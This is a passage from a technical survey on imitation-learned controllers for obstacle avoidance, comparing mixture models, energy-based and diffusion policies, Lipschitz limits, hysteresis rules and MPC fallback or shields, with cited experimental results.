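where $x_1$ and $v_1$ are the car's position and speed, $a_1$ is the braking it can always achieve, $x_2$ and $v_2$ describe the car ahead, $a_2$ is that car's strongest possible braking, and $c$ is the length of a car. In other words, the car must be able to stop in time even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. Before choosing to accelerate or keep its speed, it must also allow for the time until its next decision.

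The researchers then checked two networks against the rule, and both failed. The networks were trained by reinforcement learning, not imitation, and chose between braking, accelerating and keeping the current speed. The second had two layers of 16 neurons and was trained with cars that often braked suddenly. It never crashed in 1,000 simulated runs behind a braking car, but the verification tool found 11,059 regions of states in which its action broke the rule. Simulations started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car and 4,852 in ordinary traffic.

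By the formula at the start of this section, 1,000 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. The verifier also examined states that the random tests seldom reached. A few of the crashes also occurred when the car braked immediately, which the proof rules out. These came from the simulator's coarse time steps and disappeared with finer ones. Developers should therefore use a finer time step to recheck any collision found by bisection.

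For the obstacle in mid-road, a comparable rule would require the car to keep at least one side within reach. Suppose that the car has half a second left and can move sideways at up to 2 metres per second. If it is a centimetre left of the centre line, it can pass only on the left, and if it is a centimetre right of the line, it can pass only on the right. A continuous network must therefore break the rule somewhere between these positions. Even a network that always passes on the right must break it, although that network would never get into this situation from a normal start. To prove that network safe, the verifier would have to exclude the states that it cannot reach.

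Neither proof covers a controller that takes camera images as input. Sun and Shoukry assume that the controller receives the robot's measured state, and Prebet and colleagues assume exact positions and speeds. A proof for an end-to-end controller would also need a mathematical description of every image the camera could produce in each state, including changes in light, weather and road markings. Chakraborty and Bansal's simulator does not need this description, but it only samples the possible images. It can therefore find failures but cannot prove that there are no others.

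## Training methods that prevent averaged actions

A continuous controller that passes an obstacle on the left in some states and on the right in others has a transition band between them, even when it is trained with a better loss, such as the one Milios and colleagues used to score actions by their consequences. Several methods therefore change what the network outputs so that the controller can jump from one manoeuvre to another. The opposite approach keeps the controller continuous and makes its output change more gradually with its input.

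### A classifier with separate regressors

A "mixture of experts" combines a classifier with several regression networks. The name has nothing to do with the MPC expert. In 2018, Tang and Hauser used such a mixture to predict whole optimal trajectories from the initial state:

1. They solved many sampled problems and kept the best plan they found for each.
2. They sorted the plans into groups, aiming for groups in which the plan changes continuously with the initial state.
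3. They trained the classifier to predict the group from the initial state.
4. They trained a separate regressor on each group.

At run time, the classifier scores every group, and only the regressor for the highest-scoring group produces a trajectory. The scores and the regressors are continuous, but the output jumps when a different group becomes the highest-scoring one.

Many mixtures blend the regressors' outputs instead, with weights

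$$P_i=\frac{e^{c_i/\varepsilon}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\varepsilon}},$$

where $c_i$ is the score of group $i$ and $\varepsilon$ sets how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose that in the running example the left score exceeds the right score by $ky$ at an offset of $y$. The blended lateral speed is then

$$u=\frac{w\tanh(ky/2\varepsilon)-y}{\tau},$$

which is zero on the centre line. Blending thus brings back the transition band, with a width proportional to $\varepsilon/k$.

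Tang and Hauser compared their mixture with a single network on the pendulum and on a simulated vehicle. The vehicle had to stop at a given point, facing a given direction, on empty ground. Its best plan could switch abruptly between turning left and right, or between driving forwards and backwards. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

| Task | Single network | Mixture, groups chosen by hand | Mixture, automatic grouping |
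|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (1,000 runs) | 717 | 998 | 970 to 1,000 |
| Vehicle (10,000 runs) | 6,729 | 9,975 | 9,413 |

On a drone task without obstacles, both kinds of model succeeded in all 1,000 runs. This suggests that the mixture helps by handling the jumps, not by being a better model in general.

The classifier assigned about 3 per cent of the pendulum's test states and 1 per cent of the vehicle's to the wrong group. These errors usually do little harm, because they tend to happen near a switching boundary, where both manoeuvres are nearly equally good.

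Training the classifier and regressors further together reduced the number of successful pendulum runs from 998 to between 896 and 969, even though the prediction error fell from 0.030 to between 0.026 and 0.028. The classifier sends some examples near the boundary to the wrong regressor, which then learns to average the two groups.

The mixture made the drone cut into obstacles less deeply, but did not stop it entirely. When the drone had to fly round a sphere with a radius between 1 and 5 units, its deepest intrusion averaged 0.315 units with a single network and 0.043 with the mixture. Tang and Hauser recommend adding a safety margin or a separate collision-avoidance step. Automatic grouping gave a larger average intrusion (0.167) than groups chosen by hand, even though its classifier was more accurate (96 per cent compared with 89), perhaps because groups that are easy to recognise can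 still contain jumps.

In all these tests, the classifier chose a side once per run, so the tests do not show how often measurement errors would make it change sides if it chose again at every step.

Lee and colleagues' network chooses only the side on which to pass each obstacle and leaves the action to MPC, so the constraints still apply. The controller solves at most two optimisation problems per control period instead of sixteen. In 100 simulated runs through mixed traffic, it achieved 93 per cent of the expert's success rate and needed 18.6 milliseconds per period on one processor thread, about half the time the expert needed on sixteen threads. The network has to consider the obstacles together, because versions that judged each one separately never changed sides when a neighbouring obstacle closed the gap, and they got stuck.

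### Mixture density networks

A mixture density network takes the state as input and outputs a probability distribution over actions, made up of $K$ bell curves:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(x)\,\mathcal N\bigl(a;\mu_k(x),\sigma_k^2(x)\bigr).$$

The network computes the weight $\alpha_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and width $\sigma_k$ of every curve. Training minimises the average of $-\log p(a\mid x)$ over the recorded actions. The controller can then draw an action at random from $p(a\mid x)$ or use the centre of the curve with the largest weight. Under the second rule, the action jumps where the largest weight changes from one curve to another, as in Zou and colleagues' mixture policy.

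Suppose the recordings on the centre line contain lateral speeds of +0.5 and −0.5 metres per second equally often. The best single bell curve is centred at zero with a width of 0.5 and gives an average loss of 0.73. Two curves centred at the recorded speeds, each with a width of 0.05, give an average loss of −1.38. Because training minimises the loss, it favours two separate manoeuvres over their average.

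The designer has to choose the number of curves, $K$, in advance, and Marquez Julbe and colleagues point out that the right value is hard to know in practice. One obstacle needs two curves, but four obstacles may need sixteen. With too few curves, at least one has to cover several manoeuvres, and its centre may lie between them.

Mixture density networks can also be hard to train on images. Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, trained networks on 2,000 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm pushing a block to a target. A mixture density network succeeded in every test run when given the objects' positions, but in only 10 per cent of runs when given camera images. A network trained on the squared error succeeded in 87 per cent of runs with camera images.

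### Choosing the action with the lowest energy

Florence and colleagues proposed a different method, in which the network takes both an observation $o$ and a candidate action $a$ and outputs a single number, the energy $E(o,a)$. The controller uses the action with the lowest energy,

$$\hat a=\arg\min_a E(o,a).$$

Training adjusts the network so that each recorded action has a lower energy than alternative actions generated for the same demonstration. In use, the controller searches for the action with the lowest energy by sampling many candidates or by gradient descent on the energy.

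The lowest point can jump even if the energy is smooth. For a car near the centre line and two seconds from the obstacle, a suitable energy would be

$$E(y,u)=(u^2-0.25)^2-yu.$$

On the line, this function has two equally deep valleys, at lateral speeds of +0.5 and −0.5 metres per second. One centimetre to either side, the valley on that side is deeper by about 0.01. Crossing the line therefore changes the energy only slightly, but the action jumps by about 1 metre per second.

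Florence and colleagues proved that a continuous network can represent any expert in this way to any desired accuracy, even if the expert's action jumps or the expert has several actions for one state. The controller's action will be close to one that the expert would take at the same state or a nearby one. Near a switching boundary, the controller may therefore take the action from the wrong side, but it will not average the two actions. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the relative depth of the valleys moves the boundary by a centimetre.

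In one experiment that isolates the effect of a jump, a simulated point had to approach one target and then switch abruptly to a second. After training on 2,000 demonstrations, the energy method succeeded in 95 per cent of runs in spaces of up to 16 dimensions, while squared-error training reached that rate only up to 8 dimensions.

On a real robot arm with a camera, the energy method inserted a block into a slot with a 1-millimetre tolerance in 83 per cent of 60 trials, counting partial insertions as half. The squared-error network scored 7 per cent. Jumps may not explain this whole difference, because the energy method may also generalise better from images. When the networks had to locate a dot in an image, a task with no jumps and only one correct answer, the energy method's error was 10 to 100 times smaller when training examples were scarce. The energy method did worse than squared-error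 training on two of three simulated kitchen tasks, and it needs more computation both in training and in use.

### Diffusion models that copy MPC

Marquez Julbe and colleagues trained a diffusion model on their robot-arm recordings. The model takes the joint positions and the target as input and outputs a plan of joint velocities for the next two seconds. They mixed recorded plans with random noise and trained the network to recover the originals. To generate a new plan, the model starts from pure noise and runs five steps, each of which estimates the clean plan and removes some of the noise.

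The network learns by minimising a squared error, but the result is not an average. To see why, suppose the recorded actions are +0.5 and −0.5, equally often, and the network receives the noisy value

$$s=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,n,$$

where $n$ is standard normal noise and $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean action. The estimate with the smallest squared error is

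$$\mathbb E[a\mid s]=0.5\tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,s}{2(1-\bar\alpha)}\right).$$

With pure noise, the estimate is zero, the average of the two actions. For $s=0.3$, the estimate is 0.10 at $\bar\alpha=0.5$ and 0.45 at $\bar\alpha=0.9$. As the noise disappears, it approaches one of the recorded actions.

The model settles on an action at random, so successive plans can belong to different manoeuvres. Marquez Julbe and colleagues made two changes to prevent this switching and the vibration that came with it. The first, called guidance, pulls each new plan towards the previous one at every denoising step, much as a warm start does in MPC. The second adds fresh noise only in the early denoising steps, where it can still affect which solution the model selects. In later steps, fresh noise mainly makes the motion rough.

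| Controller | Switches between solutions | Median jerk (rad/s³) | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 0.15% | 8 | 93.2% |
| Squared-error network | 0% | 89 | 10.3% |
| Diffusion, unmodified | 3.00% | 1,149 | 96.3% |
| Diffusion with guidance | 0.08% | 2,404 | 95.7% |
| Diffusion with guidance and less noise | 0.01% | 58 | 95.8% |

The success rates do not reflect the switching, since the unmodified model succeeded slightly more often than the final version but shook too much for the researchers to run it on the real arm. On the real arm, the final version succeeded in 93 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 88 per cent for MPC. This does not show that its plans were better, because it updated its commands 250 times per second, compared with 10 for MPC, and the researchers had removed MPC's worst solutions from the training data. MPC was also more precise, with a final position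 error of 3.7 millimetres, compared with 6.2 for the final version.

A diffusion model can also generate many plans at once for the controller to choose from. Choosing the plan with the lowest MPC cost out of 100 raised the success rate in simulation from 95.8 to 97.5 per cent, but increased the computation time on a graphics processor from 0.85 to 4.5 milliseconds. If the controller cannot calculate the cost, it can group similar plans and choose one from the largest group, which gave a success rate of 96.1 per cent.

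Selection also reduced collisions with a ball-shaped obstacle of 20 centimetres radius. The arm stayed out of the ball, or entered it by no more than 2 millimetres, in 95.1 per cent of runs when the controller picked a plan it had checked for collisions, up from 88.5 per cent. MPC achieved 100 per cent.

These results come from an arm, not a car, and an arm can hesitate between two postures and still reach its target. The model also received exact joint positions instead of camera images, and the obstacle did not move, so the experiments do not show whether guidance would keep the controller following a plan that has become unsafe.

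*ZipDrift* tests generation and selection on a simulated car that has to overtake an opponent. The generator is a network that adjusts the cost function of an MPC controller instead of outputting steering commands. The controller plans only 0.15 seconds ahead, and the adjustments are meant to move the car to one side before the opponent comes within that horizon. The generator learns from the costs of simulated drives. A second network, the critic, estimates the cost of each candidate adjustment, and the controller uses the one with the lowest estimate. The table compares this generator with a mixture density network on 1,000 new situations, with each network trained five times.

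| Candidates | Crashes, *ZipDrift* generator | Crashes, mixture density network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 0.70% | 1.56% |
| 8 | 0.46% | 0.90% |
| 64 | 1.12% | 1.28% |

Too many candidates made the results worse, because the search more often found adjustments whose cost the critic underestimated. The difference between the two methods at eight candidates is also uncertain, since their crash rates in another 1,000 situations were 0.74 and 0.76 per cent. The controller chose one adjustment at the start and kept it throughout the 2.4-second drive, so the experiment does not test switching between manoeuvres.

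### Noise that leads to neither manoeuvre

A generative policy turns random noise $z$ into an action $G(x,z)$. If the map from noise to actions is continuous and produces both left and right passes, some noise values must lead to actions in between. Datres and colleagues proved a limit on how many manoeuvres a smooth map can produce. Suppose that at a given state the manoeuvres are at least $\Delta$ apart, and that the map has Lipschitz constant $L_z$ with respect to the noise. The number of manoeuvres that each have a probability above $p$ is then at most

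$$1+\left\lfloor\frac{2}{p}\left(|\Phi^{-1}(p)|+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\right)\frac{L_z}{\Delta}\right\rfloor,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A policy that covers many distant manoeuvres therefore needs a steep map.

For example, when the vehicle is on the centre line, a policy might multiply a standard normal noise value by $L_z$ and clip the result to between −0.5 and +0.5 metres per second. The probability of an action strictly between the two manoeuvres is then 38 per cent for $L_z=1$, 4 per cent for $L_z=10$ and 0.4 per cent for $L_z=100$.

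One such command does little harm if the controller draws new noise a moment later, but drawing new noise at every step can make the car alternate between left and right. *ZipDrift* suggests reusing the same noise throughout a drive, an untested idea that would stop the random alternation. However, fixed noise makes the policy a continuous function of the state. If it passes an obstacle on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others, it still fails from some positions.

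Datres and colleagues measured the trade-off in four simulated navigation tasks where the policy planned a whole path from a single image. In the tasks with two and four manoeuvres, the maps were steep, almost no noise led to invalid paths between manoeuvres, and the success rates were 100 and 99 per cent. In the two tasks with 16 manoeuvres, the maps were less steep, about half of the noise sampled between manoeuvres led to invalid paths, and the success rates were 47 and 41 per cent. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so steepness may not explain the whole gap. A deterministic regression network failed in every run of all four tasks.

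Some generative policies encode the manoeuvre in a hidden variable, and training penalises the information this variable carries about the recorded action. Datres and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty removes the information needed to tell manoeuvres apart. They expect the default penalty in ACT, a widely used robot-learning method, to produce policies with only one manoeuvre.

### Whether covering several manoeuvres explains the success

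Generative policies may owe much of their success to something other than preventing averaged actions. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion models, on 28 robot benchmarks. With the same network architecture, the two performed about equally well on most tasks. Flow policies were clearly better on only a few, which required high precision.

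The researchers also tested whether the flow policies had learned separate manoeuvres. In a block-pushing task, they placed the robot where going left and going right were equivalent, and every sampled action went to the same side. They then replaced random samples with the average of 64 samples, which should sharply reduce success if the samples contain opposite manoeuvres. Success fell only from 97 to 95 per cent in block pushing and from 80 to 76 per cent in a tool-hanging task.

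In another test, Pan and colleagues collected new tool-hanging data from a deterministic expert, which removed any conflicts between demonstrations. The flow policy still beat regression, by 72 to 64 per cent. Its lead had been larger with the original human data, at 78 to 58, so hidden conflicts in that data may explain part of it. They attribute the advantage mainly to computing the action in several steps, with a training target for each step and some added noise. A deterministic policy with only two such steps performed about as well as the flow policies.

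They attribute the missing manoeuvres to sparse demonstrations. Two recordings rarely contain different actions for nearly the same observation, so both regression networks and flow policies can learn a steep function that switches between manoeuvres. The functions learned by the regression networks were slightly steeper.

This is less likely to hold for an MPC expert, which can solve millions of problems and produce different solutions for nearly the same state. Marquez Julbe and colleagues recorded tens of millions of plans, and regression failed on them. Their diffusion model had more than twice as many parameters as the regression network. Pan and colleagues criticise such unequal comparisons, but the difference in size can hardly explain a gap of 10 to 96 per cent.

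*ZipDrift* contains a cleaner test, because it changes only the expert's choices, not the regression network. Across 200 situations, the car crashed in 0.5 per cent when the expert always took the lower-cost of its two solutions, 4.5 per cent when the expert used a single starting guess, and 16.5 per cent when it chose at random between solutions of almost equal cost. These figures come from a single training run per expert, but the increase is large. Developers who can make the expert's choices consistent may not need a generative model.

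A controller also doesn't need to reproduce every manoeuvre if it reliably completes one. Datres and colleagues' regression network controlled a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. It averaged the two and never succeeded, whereas a generative policy that had collapsed to one of them succeeded in 85 per cent of runs.

Driving data can cause a similar collapse. *DIVER* (2025) reports that diffusion planners trained on one recorded trajectory per scene tend to generate paths close to that trajectory. An MPC expert could instead supply several solutions for each scene. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a basic diffusion policy that could express both left and right turns but behaved inconsistently in complex city driving. The paper addresses this by also training the same image features on an ordinary regression task. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists using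 generative models to imitate set-valued MPC among the field's research questions.

### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

The opposite approach is to prevent steep transitions. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, train a controller to match the expert as closely as possible while keeping its Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit. The controller maps the measured state to one action, and the limit prevents it from representing a jump in that action.

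The researchers tested this on a simulated vehicle following a path, with a linear expert whose Lipschitz constant was 0.51. A controller whose Lipschitz constant was limited to 1 copied the expert exactly. A controller limited to 0.1 followed the path less accurately, but measurement errors of up to 0.5 hardly changed its performance. The same errors made the expert and the controller limited to 1 noticeably worse.

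Al Makdah and colleagues also prove bounds on the controller's stability and on its extra cost compared with the expert. The proofs assume that the expert has a finite Lipschitz constant, so they do not cover an expert whose action jumps from left to right.

Lowering the limit $L$ on how much the command can change per unit change in the measurement makes a controller less sensitive to sensor errors but causes it to fail from more starting positions in front of an obstacle. A measurement error of $\varepsilon$ can change the command by at most $L\varepsilon$. By the earlier bound, a controller that passes on both sides fails from every start within $we^{-LT}$ of the one that ends at the obstacle's centre. The table gives both figures for a car that starts two seconds from the obstacle.

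| Limit $L$ (1/s) | Largest change of command from a 2 cm error (m/s) | Distance within which every start fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 37 cm |
| 1 | 0.02 | 14 cm |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.8 cm |
| 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.12 mm |

A slope limit does much less harm if the controller always passes on the same side, because there is then no jump to smooth out. It can also work well if the controller first selects a manoeuvre and then uses a separate regressor for each one. In the running example, the left and right plans both have a slope of only $1/\tau$, or 0.5 per second when the obstacle is two seconds away. At that distance, two regressors with that limit could copy the plans exactly, and a classifier could switch between them. The limit would have to rise closer to the obstacle, reaching 2 per second at half a second away. Sensor errors would change this controller's action only slightly away from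 the switching boundary, but near it a small error could still make the classifier choose the other side.

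## Holding to a choice: memory, hysteresis and fallback control

A controller that selects one manoeuvre at a time never blends two manoeuvres, but repeated small sensor errors near a switching boundary can keep reversing its choice until the car hits the obstacle. Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that, in continuous time, arbitrarily small measurement errors can keep any controller that acts only on the current measurement from reaching a target behind an obstacle, even if its actions can jump. A controller that also remembers its previous choice can avoid this problem.

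### A stored side and a threshold

Suppose the car in the running example stores "left" or "right" and always steers for the stored side. The sign of its first measurement $\hat y$ sets the side. The car then switches from left to right only when $\hat y<-h$, and from right to left only when $\hat y>h$. This is hysteresis, because the car needs stronger evidence to reverse its choice than to make it.

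Let every measurement be wrong by at most $e$. If the first reading puts the car on the left, its true offset is at least $-e$. The car then moves left, so its true offset never falls below $-e$ and no later reading falls below $-2e$. A threshold of

$$h\ge 2e$$

therefore prevents every reversal, however often the car measures its position and whether the errors are random or chosen by an adversary.

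A threshold $h$ between $e$ and $2e$ allows at most one reversal. To change from left to right, the car needs a reading below $-h$, so its true offset is below $-h+e$. It then moves right, and later readings stay below $-h+2e$. This is no more than $h$, so the car cannot change back. If $h$ is smaller than $e$, an adversary can alternate readings of $-e$ and $+e$ for a car on the centre line and reverse its choice at every step.

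With $h=10$ centimetres, an adversary limited to 5 centimetres can no longer hold the car in front of the obstacle. The adversary can only make the car take the longer side, as long as a 5-centimetre safety margin covers the error in its aim.

Passing on the longer side adds little to the cost. In the worst case, a car that is two seconds from the obstacle and 5 centimetres right of the line passes on the left, at a cost of 0.551 instead of 0.451. If the starting positions and the errors are both uniformly distributed, wrong first choices raise the average cost over all starts by a fraction $(e/w)^2$, or 0.25 per cent. The rule can add more to the cost if a gust pushes the car to 15 centimetres right of the line without any reading passing the threshold. Two seconds from the obstacle, the left pass would then have a cost of 0.661, compared with 0.361 for the right.

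### Hysteresis inside MPC

Tuna and colleagues built the same idea into the optimisation. Their "MPC with logic" has a separate cost function for each manoeuvre. It keeps the current manoeuvre unless its cost exceeds $\mu$ times the lowest cost available, where $\mu$ is a number above one. In the running example, the car then changes sides when it is on the wrong side of the line by more than

$$h=w\,\frac{\sqrt{\mu}-1}{\sqrt{\mu}+1}.$$

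For $\mu=1.5$ this is 10 centimetres, at any distance from the obstacle. The threshold in the rule that Lee and colleagues gave their MPC expert shrinks from 10 centimetres at two seconds to 5 centimetres at one second, then stays at 5. The rule therefore prevents all reversals only for errors of up to 2.5 centimetres.

Tuna and colleagues tested their rule on the vehicle that had to move at least 0.5 to either side of an obstacle, with measurement errors of up to 0.8. Hysteresis replaces the single switching boundary with two parallel lines $2h$ apart. The table gives results for 50,000 runs per setting.

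| Distance between the lines | Crashes, 0.1 between decisions | Crashes, 0.001 between decisions | Average changes of side, 0.001 between decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard MPC) | 5,110 | 6,125 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 1,575 | 2,638 | 101 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 298 | 17.7 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

They also prove that the vehicle never crashes if the errors are at most half the distance between the lines ($h\ge e$) and it starts far enough away to make the one reversal this condition allows. This error tolerance does not shrink as decisions become more frequent, unlike that of a controller without memory. For errors of 0.8 the proof requires a distance of 1.6, so the distance in the last row is slightly too small for the guarantee to apply, but no run crashed.

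Their other version, "MPC with memory", stores the next few actions of the previous plan instead of a side. The controller follows them unless the best plan that begins with them has a cost more than $\mu$ times that of the best plan overall. With five stored actions and $\mu=1.4$, the vehicle got past the moving obstacle that had blocked standard MPC indefinitely. The controller still measures at every step and can drop the stored actions, unlike one that executes several actions without measuring.

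A fixed difference in cost can replace the ratio. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (Wang and Tayebi, 2024) presents a controller that switches only when another option's cost is lower by at least a fixed gap. Without disturbances, the cost never rises between switches and each switch lowers it by at least the gap, so the number of switches is limited. With an initial cost of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, for example, the controller can switch at most five times. The controller also smooths the command, which therefore does not jump when the stored option changes.

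For road driving, *An HMDP-MPC Decision-making Framework with Adaptive Safety Margins and Hysteresis* (Li, Liu and Chen, 2026) combines MPC with a decision process over discrete manoeuvres. It adds speed-dependent safety margins and a hysteresis rule that takes predictions into account. In the diffusion model of Marquez Julbe and colleagues, guidance towards the previous plan has a similar effect without explicitly storing a side.

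### Hybrid feedback around obstacles

*A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2019) describes a hybrid controller for avoiding one round obstacle. The controller stores one of three modes: heading for the target, passing the obstacle on one side, or passing it on the other.

Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 1 metre and its centre is 4 metres from the target. The designer might choose distances of 1.3 and 1.6 metres from the centre, and the controller then works as follows:

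1. The vehicle heads straight for the target.
2. If it comes within 1.3 metres of the obstacle's centre while still getting closer, the controller stores one of the two avoidance modes.
3. The vehicle moves round the obstacle at a constant distance from its centre.
4. The controller returns to the first mode when the vehicle is some way past the point where the direct route to the target stops approaching the obstacle, or if something pushes it beyond 1.6 metres.

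The regions for heading to the target and for avoidance overlap, so although an error of a few centimetres at 1.3 metres can start avoidance slightly early or late, it cannot immediately end it. Each of the two avoidance modes has a line behind the obstacle where its command would be zero and the vehicle would stall, so the controller does not use that mode within a cone around the line. The two cones do not overlap, so at least one mode is always available. Where both are available, the controller can use either.

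Berkane and colleagues extended the design to any number of separate ellipsoidal obstacles in two or more dimensions. They prove that the vehicle never enters an obstacle, because its velocity never points inwards at an obstacle's surface. They also prove that it reaches the target from every free starting position after a limited number of mode changes. Each detour eventually leaves the vehicle closer to the target by at least a fixed amount, so it cannot make detours forever.

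The proof that the vehicle arrives requires extra space between long, flat obstacles, while round obstacles only have to be separate. Without that extra space, one detour can lead into another before the vehicle has made any progress, and it may circulate safely without ever arriving.

The proofs assume stationary obstacles and a vehicle that can immediately move in any direction. A car with a fixed forward speed cannot circle an obstacle at a constant distance. Berkane and colleagues show that the controller tolerates some measurement error, but not how much. The hysteresis calculation and the bound from Tuna and colleagues give the size of the tolerable error, so they are more useful for the obstacle in mid-road.

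### Adding memory to a learned controller

Hysteresis cannot correct an ordinary network's averaged action, because the network outputs only a steering angle, not a choice of left or right that hysteresis could hold. The designer has to separate the two manoeuvres before adding hysteresis.

De Priester and colleagues do this for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They train an ordinary controller, find the positions where its paths diverge to the left and right, and divide the state space there. They extend each part a little way across the dividing line and train a separate controller on each extended part, so neither network has to learn a jump. A stored variable determines which controller drives, and changes only when the vehicle leaves the active controller's extended part.

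The test used a vehicle that moves forward at constant speed towards an obstacle. With measurement errors of magnitude 0.1, the ordinary controller crashed when started from the centre line. The version with memory passed the obstacle from all five starting positions tested, whichever side it had stored at the start.

Their rule for the width of the overlap is too weak, however. It requires the overlap to be wider than the error, but the overlap runs from $-h$ to $h$, so by the calculation above it must be at least twice as wide as the error. With an error of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.11, alternating errors could still reverse a vehicle on the centre line at every step. The simulations show only that the overlap was at least 0.11 wide, so it may have been wide enough to prevent this.

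In *MultiHyRL*, De Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024) applied the method to scenes with eight and ten obstacles. The vehicle received its distance and direction to the target and a small overhead image of its surroundings. A second stored variable recorded which obstacle the vehicle was avoiding. They trained the controllers on a single obstacle and used a geometric transformation to apply the results to the others.

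The measurement error changed sign at every step, which is close to the worst case for a selector. The ordinary controller got stuck in front of obstacles from a few starting positions without error, and from many more with it. The controller with memory reached the target from every start tested in all four error settings, usually by a slightly longer route when there was no error. The obstacles were far enough apart that the vehicle never saw two at once. The errors affected the position from which the simulator drew the image but not individual pixels, so the test provides little evidence about attacks on a camera.

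The same approach should suit a network that copies MPC. If the network also receives the expert's stored side as an input, recordings of left and right passes for the same state no longer conflict, and each side has its own plan that varies smoothly across the centre line. At run time, a separate threshold rule has to set the side, because otherwise the network would again have to learn the abrupt switch between sides.

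### When to give up the stored side

A stored choice can become wrong when the scene changes. Tuna and colleagues warn that too large a $\mu$ can make a controller keep its choice when it should switch. Suppose a car 20 centimetres left of the line is passing on the left when a cyclist enters the gap there. A rule based only on the car's offset would keep left, because the offset is still far from the threshold on the right.

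The controller therefore also has to check whether each side is still possible. If the car can move sideways at up to $u_{\max}$, it can certainly still pass on the left when the gap is clear and

$$w-\hat y+e\le u_{\max}\,\tau,$$

and on the right when the same holds with $+\hat y$ in place of $-\hat y$. A workable rule for abandoning a choice is:

1. While the stored side is possible, keep it unless the reading passes $h$ on the other side and that side is possible too.
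2. If the stored side is no longer possible but the other one is, change at once, whatever the offset.
3. After a change under step 2, do not change again before the obstacle.
4. If the stored side is impossible and no change is available, brake.

With $u_{\max}=2$ metres per second and an error of up to 5 centimetres, the car in the example needs 0.625 seconds to be sure of passing on the right. It changes sides if the cyclist appears 1.5 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, and brakes if only 0.6 seconds remain. A car with inertia and a steering delay has to decide sooner, about 1.1 seconds before the obstacle in the earlier example.

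Step 3 prevents the check from causing reversals. Near the centre line, the two sides become impossible at almost the same moment, so without this step measurement errors could make first one side and then the other appear to be the only way through. A false detection of a cyclist could also trigger an unnecessary change. If there is time, the controller can wait for the detection to persist over several images. Three images take 0.15 seconds at 20 images per second.

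### Returning control to the planner

A car can also return control to MPC when the network's output looks unreliable. The system in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* estimates this in two ways. It runs each image through the network many times, with a different random set of connections switched off each time, and measures how much the steering angles differ. This spread should be large for images unlike the training data. The network also has an output $\sigma^2$ that learns the expected squared error of its steering angle $\mu$, by minimising

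$$\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\log\sigma^2$$

over the expert's recorded actions $a$.

The researchers set the handover threshold by trial and error, rewarding completed runs and every time step in which the network was driving. Without the second reward, the best threshold would have been zero, with MPC always in control. In the driving simulator, the handover came in time at 5 metres per second, but the uncertainty rose much later than the researchers wanted, and this delay would matter more at higher speeds.

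Their tests used unfamiliar objects and, for a cart balancing a pole, sudden changes of mass. None measured uncertainty near a switching boundary, where familiar scenes and plentiful data may surround the transition band. Whether the estimate would rise there probably depends on the data:

- If the recordings contain left and right passes equally often for the same state, the network learns their average and an estimated error as large as either correct command, so the handover should work.
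- If each state has one recorded action and the band is wide enough to contain many training states, the network makes large errors on them, and $\sigma$ can learn to predict these.
- If the band lies in a narrow gap between demonstrations, there are no recorded errors to learn from. The spread rises only if the randomly reduced networks place the transition at different offsets. If they all draw the same straight line across the gap, they agree on the wrong action.

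The five networks in Chakraborty and colleagues' taxiing task sometimes agreed in this way. For a selector, a small margin between its two best manoeuvres would be a more direct trigger.

Handing control to MPC creates another switching boundary, where the uncertainty equals the threshold. Suppose the car is 11 centimetres right of the line, two seconds from the obstacle, and MPC is keeping to its choice to pass on the left while the network would pass on the right. MPC commands 0.555 metres per second to the left and the network 0.445 to the right. If the uncertainty fluctuates around the threshold, control alternates between them and the car barely moves sideways. In the procedure that set the threshold, MPC kept control for the rest of the run once it had taken over. On a long journey, control has to return to the network eventually, so the threshold for returning it should be lower than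 the threshold for handing it to MPC. Whichever controller takes over should also use the stored side.

Falling back to MPC loses part of the benefit of using a network. The car must still carry the computer and accurate sensors that MPC needs, and the AutoRally group meant its camera network to make them unnecessary.

### Shields

A shield replaces a command when it expects the current state or action to lead to a failure, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield built without access to the original controller's internals. The researchers took safe simulated runs, searched for small changes of state that made the controller fail later, and trained a classifier to recognise the states that followed those changes. They then trained a second controller to return the system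 to safety whenever the classifier raises an alarm.

They tested shields for 20 trained controllers, whose tasks included controlling simulated robots, an F-16 and lines of cars that had to keep a safe distance. The defence's success rate ranged from 82.6 per cent for one four-legged robot to 100 per cent for a pendulum, a helicopter and two lines of cars. None of the tasks involved choosing which side of an obstacle to pass. The classifier also chooses again at every step, so it could alternate between the two controllers near its decision boundary.

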